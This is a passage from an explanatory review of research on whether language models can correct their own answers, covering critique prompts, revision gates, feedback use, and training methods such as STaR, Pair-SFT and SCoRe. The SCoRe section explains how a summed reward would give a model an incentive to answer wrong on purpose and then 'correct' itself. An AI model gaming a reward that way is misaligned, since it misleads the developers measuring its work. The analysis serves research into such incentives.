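They conclude that most of the improvement came from having another chance rather than from finding and fixing the error. The results for keywords and instructions fit this conclusion, since neither did better than plain retrying. Explanations did better on average, but for six of the eight models the differences weren't significant when tested separately. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it was not from the published test. On its second attempt, it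 made the same argument and submitted the same riddle. Reflection couldn't help there because the model was mistaken about the fact it needed to check.

The evidence for stored lessons is better when the agent meets the same task again later. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested a method called Self-Direction on 185 mistakes that agents had made in three benchmarks. Of the mistakes it repaired, 76.9% stayed repaired at a second encounter and 67.3% at a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for plain retrying. These percentages imply that Self-Direction initially repaired about 52 mistakes and retrying about 42, so the methods differed more in how well their repairs lasted than in how many they made. Even with stored lessons, the agent solved only 18.9% of the 185 tasks at all three encounters, compared with 9.7% for retrying.

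An agent that keeps its lessons for longer also keeps the wrong ones for longer. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that a false reflection could affect thousands of decisions if an agent runs for weeks, and describes a remedy that requires the agent to cite specific evidence for each reflection. In the mug example, the agent could have cited its own observation for the lamp's location, but it would have had no evidence for the advice to look for the lamp first.

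## Does a model improve its answer when asked to criticise it?

In the mug example, the agent had its own observations and a signal from the simulator that the attempt had failed. A model reviewing its own solution to a maths problem has neither. How often it still finds and fixes its mistakes matters for training as well as for use, because a developer who trains a model on its own revisions also trains it on any errors those revisions introduce.

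### The results of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested this with one round of critique and revision, which takes three calls to the model, and with two rounds, which take five. They ran GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and all of CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. To save money, they tested the other models on 200 questions from each. The table shows accuracy (%) before any critique, after one round and after two.

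| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

No model finished above its starting score. GPT-4 Turbo ended only two or three questions down on each test, which could be chance, while GPT-4 got 13 fewer maths problems right out of 200. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, is too large to be chance. It must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, and more than that if it also fixed some wrong answers.

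Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their answers were correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer might push it towards one of them. How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the request. When Huang and colleagues simply asked for a check and an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only half a percentage point, but Llama 2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 24.0% after one round, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

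They also offer a general explanation. If the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be the model's best response to it, and asking for a review adds no information but can lead the model away from that answer. This fits the falls in the table, but it goes too far as a general argument, because a review also lets the model do more computation, which helps on some tasks.

GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA when oracle labels kept it from revising right answers. As with Reflexion on FEVER, ruling out wrong options could account for most of the gain. Each question has five options, so picking an untried one at random after each failure would reach 87.9% within two rounds. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, while the same guessing would have taken it to 91.0%. Presumably GPT-4 often repeated an answer that the label had just ruled out.

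### Comparison at equal cost

Even when revision raises accuracy, using the extra model calls another way might have raised it more. The usual alternative is self-consistency, sampling several answers independently and taking the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared it with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A single answer scored 76.7% on the full GSM8K test.

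| Responses per problem | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 (one round of debate) | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 (two rounds of debate) | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate did better than a single answer and slightly better than a vote among three. With the same number of responses, though, voting did better, and its lead grew from 2.1 to 5.2 points. Even this comparison understates the computation debate needs, since each copy of the model also has to read what the others wrote. Huang and colleagues regard debate, like voting, as a way of reaching agreement among several answers, not as a form of correction. One likely reason it does this less well than voting is that the copies influence one another, so a persuasive mistake can spread, while independent mistakes tend to differ.

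Two rounds of self-criticism took five calls and left GPT-3.5 at 74.7%, below the accuracy of its first answers. A vote among three answers, tested on a slightly older version of the model, raised accuracy by almost six points. A developer who wanted better training targets for maths in 2023 would have done better to sample several answers and take a vote than to ask for revisions.

### Conditions for success

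Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found no major study in which a prompted model improved its own answers on general tasks under fair conditions, meaning that the first answer gets the same information and effort as the correction. Reflexion's use of answer keys on HotPotQA and Self-Refine's weak first prompts both fail this standard.

Research has found that prompting alone can get a model to improve its answer when checking the answer is much easier than producing it. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for instance, can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers to make 24. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes a single calculation.

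On other tasks, the model needs either reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or training. Most of the supervised methods in the survey used over 100,000 examples to train the critic, often with critiques from people or a stronger model, and it was unclear whether a small set would be enough. Kamoi and colleagues also point out that a comparison can still be unfair when the model has outside help, because a search engine that can check an answer could usually have helped to write it.

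The survey lists Constitutional AI among the studies with weak first answers, because nobody had told the model to be harmless before it answered. This is a reasonable criticism of claims about self-correction. It matters less for training data, where the revision has to be better than the text a developer could get by other means. One of those means is telling the model to behave well, but in Kutasov and colleagues' advice data, that wasn't enough without rewriting.

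According to the survey, models can usually improve an answer when the feedback is reliable, but they seldom produce reliable feedback on their own work.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Newer models improve their answers more than the negative results of 2023 would suggest, though not on every task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise once, without outside information. The gains were largest on SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The model receives a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" and must set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

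The next table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions, and the rates in the table were calculated from those shares.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fix / break rate | HLE accuracy | HLE fix / break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
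| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and left nearly all the right ones alone. Accuracy also rose on HLE, but four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and gained only because they had so few right answers to begin with. If each question had five options, for example, random guessing would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% could improve by picking new answers at random. The two sets of revisions would differ greatly in quality as training data, since about 93% of DeepSeek's revised answers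 are correct on SAT but only about 20% on HLE.

Part of the SAT gain may come from the prompts. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause, while the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues avoided adding task information in the second step, but the same advice in the first prompt might have produced some of the improvement. They also did not compare revision with voting at equal compute. A short program can check a SAT solution perfectly, and the tasks on which models revise best without help are often those where a developer could easily get a verifier.

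A second analysis used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy it is to verify answers to each task. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision on average (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). Gains also tended to be larger on tasks rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles that the two models had rated harder to verify than most of the other tasks, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains.

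Models can also revise for no good reason. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns when invited to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It revised far less often in the other two games.

### When to accept a revision

A developer could try to predict which questions revision will help on and which it will hurt on. Zhang's 2026 study of GSM8K revisions, mentioned earlier, tested this with 29 open models. The study also used BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, in which the model decides whether some correlations support a causal claim. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

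Changing the instruction did not solve the problem. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger encouragement to switch led models to correct more wrong answers but abandon even more right ones. An instruction can also make a model too cautious. On GSM8K, Zhang told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model corrected none of its wrong answers and kept all 533 right ones. This resembles behaviour collapse, but it happened without any training.

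Zhang then trained a small classifier, called a "gate", for each model and task. The gate determines whether to ask for a revision, based on the first answer and signs of the model's confidence in it. It requires questions with known answers only during training.

| Model and task | First answers | All revised | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
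| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, revision did harm without the gate but helped with it, because the gate let through mostly good revisions. For Llama, the gate added almost nothing to the gain from revision alone, and for Qwen3-Coder it eliminated that gain entirely. Zhang considers the gate results exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't always show that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate.

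Qwen3-Coder's large gain may also come from answering "no" more often rather than from better reasoning. The revision prompt was to correct any answer that the premises didn't justify, which favours "no", and "no" is the right answer to most Corr2Cause questions.

### Gains and losses from answer format

Like Llama-3.1-8B's 17.4%, Qwen3-4B's starting score in Zhang's results is suspiciously low. The model supposedly solved only 10.2% of the GSM8K problems. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) describes one way such scores can arise. The scoring program looks for a final answer in a set format. If the model reaches its length limit before giving one, or copies a placeholder from the prompt, the program finds no answer and marks the response wrong. If the revision then gives the answer in the required format, accuracy rises even if the model's solution hasn't changed.

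Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change = content + recovered − lost.

The content part is the net change on questions where the program could read both the first answer and the revision. The recovered part is the share of all questions where it could read only the revision, and the revision was right. The lost part is the share of all questions where the first answer was right but the program couldn't read the revision. The study measured these parts for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and for Gemma-4-12B. The figures below are in percentage points.

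| Model and task | Total change | Content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU (exam questions) | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH (competition maths) | +10.3 | 0 | +10.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC (school science) | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | 0.7 |

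The large gains at the top of the table come almost entirely from recovered answers. Gemma never changed its answer in the cases where the program could read both versions. The two smallest Qwen models changed up to a fifth of their readable answers, mostly for the worse. The 2-billion-parameter model seems to have gained eight points on MMLU, even though its readable answers got worse. TriviaQA is an exception, where the content of the answers improved slightly at both 4 and 9 billion parameters.

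The prompt format can also make revision look harmful. An earlier set of prompts often caused the models to run out of tokens while revising, and the 2-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score dropped by 21.3 points after revision. With better prompts, it dropped by 1.7 points. Cut-off reviews may therefore have contributed to some of the drops reported since 2023.

An unreadable first answer might still hide a real change of mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the text the models had already written and forced them to end it with an answer in the right format. The 9-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU then shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Across the six tests with the most unreadable first answers, this step closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. (The abstract gives this figure for 14 tests and the main text for eight, but it matches only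 six rows of the results.)

The remaining 5.3 points could be a real benefit, because a second call lets a model finish its reasoning if it ran out of room in the first. That benefit would come from the extra space, not the criticism. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU, none of it in the content of its answers, but the program could read both answers for only about half of the questions, so this is weak evidence about large models in general.

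The same problem could affect training. A model trained on recovered answers may learn to finish on time and use the required format. Its test scores would rise, and it would seem to have learned from correcting its mistakes, even though the training data contained hardly any corrections.

### Acting on a correct report

To correct itself, a model has to find the error and then fix it. Failures in the experiments so far could come from either step. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tests the second step alone by having a program find the errors. The researchers gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. Exact-length tasks require a text with a given number of words that includes certain words or phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, often in particular positions. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either ban some words or limit the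 length of each sentence.

After each draft, the program lists everything that is still wrong. In an exact-length task, it reports the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model can revise up to eight times. The table shows the share of cases solved after the first draft and after the last revision.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
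|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

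The two best models were almost as bad as the others at hitting a word count in the first draft, so nearly all their success on those tasks came from revising. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 32.4% of the exact-length cases after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. A complete and correct list of faults is nearly enough for models like these to correct their answers, but it hardly helps the weakest models.

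Differences in revision success come from how the models revise rather than from the quality of their first drafts. The researchers tested this by having different models revise the same drafts in 240 exact-length cases. Starting from drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts than with its own. It succeeded with 85.4% of GLM-4's drafts, while GLM-4 succeeded with 8.3% of them.

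Training affects this ability unevenly. In a further test, the researchers kept a text fixed, varied the required word count, and measured how much each model added or cut in one revision. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B hardly shortened the text over a range of requests to delete words. Instruction tuning largely fixed this in Llama, which then came closer to the requested change both when adding and when cutting words. The tuned Qwen made fewer edits that increased the error, but it more often left the word count unchanged. A larger model was not necessarily better. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when shortening a text and still add too few when lengthening one.

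In 84.8% of the failed exact-length attempts, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word. Self-Refine keeps old drafts in the prompt to prevent repeated mistakes, but they can make repetition more likely. When the researchers removed them after a repeat, the chance that the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM-4. Their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, and with other models and tasks, removing old drafts sometimes increased repetition. Allowing more revisions didn't reliably help either. Of 144 failures that the researchers continued to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 ended in success. A developer who trains on whole traces would have to remove these repetitions or risk teaching the model to repeat itself.

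These tasks measure whether a text follows simple rules, not how well it is written, and a text can get worse when it is lengthened to reach 120 words. In Guey and Bougault's study, models rejected about 15% of program-approved edits to their own drafts. In 38 of 39 rejections, the reason was a flaw in the edit, not just a preference for the original draft. One edit, for example, added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. Some apparent failures to act on correct feedback may therefore be reasonable.

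### Feedback on reasoning

In mathematics, unlike in counting words, a model may receive a correct explanation of its mistake and still not know how to continue. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* with five models from Meta and Anthropic, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error without revealing the final answer, and the model could try again up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, in some tasks, a full solution. The nine tasks included competition maths, science questions and multiplication.

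Explanations were much more useful than simply telling the model its answer was wrong. With them, Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition, compared with about 47% without them. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues then estimated the score each model would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models scored 15 to 25% below that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

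Another model, o4-mini, classified why Claude 3.7 still got some questions wrong after ten rounds. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to Claude not incorporating clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and whether Claude used extended reasoning. Most of the other failures came from poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample. The 100% figures deserve less weight because on AIME they can cover only a handful of problems.

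Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", a term that covers both ignoring a correction and trying to follow it without having the skill. The models seemed to ignore corrections on multiple-choice questions, where they could have succeeded by ruling out one option after another but often returned to one or two that the feedback had already rejected. They seemed more likely to lack the skill when multiplying five-digit numbers under the unfamiliar rules of base 16. No model got above 20% on that task, although both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication.

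Making the models try new answers raised accuracy, but not to the estimated level. Jiang and colleagues had the two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers at each step, discarded any that had already failed, and chose at random from the rest. They found no link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, how well known the subject of a question was, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions.

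These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score nearly perfectly on the writing tasks, so the problem is probably not permanent. Jiang and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to train models to use feedback, through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but they lacked the computing resources to try it.

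## Can a model learn to correct itself by imitating corrections, or does it need reinforcement learning?

By 2024, researchers were training models on whole traces of two or more attempts. The obvious method is imitation, in which they fine-tune the model on traces that end in a right answer. In the best-known test, fine-tuning a model on its own corrections barely improved its self-correction, while reinforcement learning improved it modestly. Other groups have since reported gains from both methods, but much of the improvement comes from better first answers.

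### Imitating improved attempts

Imitation needs examples of successful corrections, and a model that is bad at correcting itself rarely produces any. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with a method called RISE. The model attempts a maths problem several times in a row, with a prompt between attempts saying that its last answer was wrong. RISE then replaces the next attempt with a better one. It either gets one from a stronger model or samples 16 from the model itself and uses the answer key to pick the best. The model learns to write this better answer after reading its own earlier attempts.

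The training is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. With s for everything the model has read so far, ỹ for the better answer and r for its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), RISE maximises

Σ exp(r/τ) log π(ỹ | s),

where the constant τ sets how much more a right answer counts than a wrong one. Easy problems would dominate this sum because they have the most right answers, so Qu and colleagues measure each reward against the average for the same problem.

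The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training. The last two columns use the most common of five answers. In one, the model writes the answers independently, and in the other, it reads its previous answers before writing each new one.

| Model | Source of better answers | First answer | Five independent answers | Five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
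| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |

With a stronger model's help, successive attempts beat independent ones. Including the model's own mistakes in the training data helped it to revise, so the gain didn't come only from ordinary distillation. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the stronger model's right answers without the earlier attempts, it reached 42.2% with independent answers and only 34.0% with successive ones.

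Without a stronger model, independent answers did better by 6.9 and 4.9 points. (The paper reports a 6.6-point gain for Mistral from successive attempts, but its scores imply 2.7.) Qu and colleagues expected closing the gap to take many more rounds of training or full reinforcement learning, which they lacked the computing resources to try.

### Imitating a model's own corrections

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the harder case, in which a model learns only from text it generated itself. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the competition problems in MATH, keeping 500 for testing. The model attempts each problem twice. The instruction it receives between attempts doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right, and the model writes no critique.

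Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of imitation. STaR keeps only the traces in which a wrong first answer became right and fine-tunes the model on them, doing this three times in all. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem and presents the second as a revision of the first, so it doesn't need successful corrections. They also tested a version of each with extra traces in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

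The table converts the paper's shares of all problems into fix and break rates, as before.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right traces | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

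The largest gain from revising was 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. STaR's training data contained no right first answers, so the model had no examples of keeping them, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often. Adding traces in which a right first answer stayed right solved this but halved the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from making any corrections. Imitation mostly taught the model to keep its first answers, and skipping the revision step would have done the same without training.

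### Distribution shift and behaviour collapse

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the trained model makes. The traces come from the original model, but training also changes the model's first answers, so it makes errors it wasn't trained to correct.

In one test, a model revised two sets of first answers at several points during Pair-SFT. One was a fixed set from the original model, and the other was a new set that the model wrote itself each time. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the fixed answers, even slightly on problems outside the training data, but worse at correcting its own.

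A similar split appeared in programming, where a model learned to repair another model's programs but not its own. With Pair-SFT, the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The second cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to leave its first answer mostly unchanged. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn the first answer into the second and divided by the combined length of the two. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. After either kind of imitation, the model made mostly small edits, and often none. It probably learns this easily from traces in which the two answers share most of their text, because copying the first answer then predicts most of the second.

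Generating fresh traces as the model changes would deal with distribution shift. It wouldn't prevent collapse, because the model could learn to copy its new answers too.

### Why reinforcement learning collapses too

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on first answers it has just written, so the mistakes it learns to correct are ones it still makes. Kumar and colleagues first tried a simple version, in which the model makes two attempts and earns a reward if the second is right. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

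This reward is 1 whether the model corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a right one. Both attempts also come from the same weights, so training that improves the second attempt tends to improve the first as well. As the model changes fewer answers, it produces fewer successful corrections for training to reinforce.

When Kumar and colleagues trained the model to make a single attempt, its accuracy on the test problems rose from 52.6% to 61.8%. Their claim that only the correcting strategy works on new problems is therefore too strong. A collapsed model can be much better at maths than it was before training and still gain nothing from its second attempt.

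### How SCoRe separates the two attempts

Their solution, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. Let r₀ be the reward for the first answer and r₁ the reward for the second, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The first stage maximises the average of

r₁ − β₂ KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)).

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for first answers have moved from those of the original model, π₀, and β₂ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the first answers about as bad as they were. The model therefore has plenty of errors to practise on, and it can earn more only by writing better second answers. (A much weaker penalty also applies to the second answers.)

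The second stage trains both attempts together and maximises the average of

r₀ + r₁ + α(r₁ − r₀) − β₁ KL,

where the KL term now covers both attempts equally. The new part is the bonus, α(r₁ − r₀), which Kumar and colleagues add to the reward for the second attempt. They set α to 10.

| First → second answer | Reward for first attempt | Bonus | Reward for second attempt, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
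| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, which removes the incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose. A deliberate mistake loses the first attempt 1 point, and the 11 points for the corrected second attempt don't count toward the first. If the rewards in each row were added together, a corrected mistake would earn 11 points and two right answers only 2, so the model would seem to benefit from making the mistake.

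Although the bonus is described as a reward for progress, on average it gives the model no extra encouragement to change an answer. It instead multiplies the weight of the second attempt by eleven, relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty. By the time the model writes its second answer, it can't change the first. If the first was right, the second gets a reward of 1 for being right and −10 for being wrong. If the first was wrong, the second gets 11 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The difference is 11 in both cases.

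One of the paper's examples asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The trained model's first solution correctly reduces this to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but gives the remainder as 1. In its second solution, the model replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24 and finds the right remainder, 3.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a successful correction can still contain bad reasoning. In one example, the problem requires a set of distinct integers whose product is 33 or −33. The model's second solution reaches the right answer, but one of the sets it lists along the way has a product of −99.

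### What SCoRe improved

For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. They also ran Self-Refine on both original models.

| Test and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
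| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training, a difference of 15.6 points. Nearly all of this difference, 14.4 points, arose because the trained model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%. The share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. That rise slightly understates the improvement in correcting errors, because SCoRe's better first answers left fewer errors to correct. Still, the trained model corrected only about one in seven of its wrong first answers.

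The 15.6-point improvement is also measured against a model whose answers get worse when it revises them, a loss a developer could have avoided by keeping the first answers. SCoRe's revised answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's first answers. Of that gain, 7.4 points came from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

The HumanEval result is better evidence of learned self-correction. First attempts got slightly worse, so the whole gain came from revising. Revision now added 12.2 points instead of 3.0, mostly because the model fixed more programs. This may be partly because the problems come with examples the model can check its program against. One problem asks for a count of the even and odd digits in a number and includes −12 as an example. The model's first program fails on the minus sign, and its second removes it.

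### Is the second attempt worth its cost?

A model trained on single attempts is the more demanding comparison for SCoRe, because it was also trained with reinforcement learning and has to generate only one answer per problem. On MATH, it scored 61.8% on its first attempt, compared with 64.4% for SCoRe after two. The 2.6-point difference is 13 problems out of 500, and some of it could be chance. When asked to revise its answers, the single-attempt model fell to 59.4%, so it had become better at maths without learning to correct itself.

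Even this small lead depends on every part of SCoRe. Second-attempt accuracy was 61.4% without the first stage, 62.6% without the bonus, and 58.4% when Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage.

A developer could also spend the extra computation on more independent answers and take a vote. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and voting among the results raised it by 10.5. This favours revision, but the test seems to have used the SCoRe model for both methods, and a vote among answers from the model trained on single attempts would have started from a higher score. When SCoRe revised its answers over ten attempts, accuracy rose only a little after the second and then levelled off.

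### Checking before revising

SCoRe makes the model write a second answer every time. Two methods from 2025 have the model judge its first answer and revise only if it finds an error.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The model first imitates traces that contain up to four attempts at a problem, each followed by a written check that ends in a verdict. Each trace is one continuous text, like the reflections in long reasoning. The failed attempts come from the model itself, and harder problems get longer traces. The imitation loss covers the checks and the final correct solution but not the failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final answer or, in another version, every attempt and every check.

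Ma and colleagues also compared checking an answer by solving the problem again, as models tend to do, with checking it without re-solving. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving gave the right verdict more often (77.3% against 61.6%) but caught fewer of the wrong first answers (56.7% against 68.0%). They chose checks without re-solving for their training data, since a model can't correct an error it hasn't noticed.

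The next table shows accuracy on MATH500, the same kind of 500-problem test set that Kumar and colleagues used.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% |

The 30.6-point jump in the last row, from only 3,111 traces, may not come from imitating corrections specifically. The same number of ordinary long solutions from a stronger reasoning model took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 80.2%, and the developer's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. The model could probably solve most of these problems already and needed only a little training to do so reliably. For Llama, imitation added 1.6 points and reinforcement learning another 5.4. Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's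 fix rate and lowered its break rate, so it improved the corrections as well as the final scores.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, skip imitation and start reinforcement learning from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The model answers, writes a verdict on its answer, and answers again only if the verdict is "wrong". It earns a reward for each correct answer and each correct verdict. Jiang and colleagues trained the other methods with the same settings, and reimplemented SCoRe because its original code isn't public. Each cell shows accuracy before and after self-correction.

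| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, average of four maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| Single attempts | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
| Plain two-attempt reinforcement learning | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
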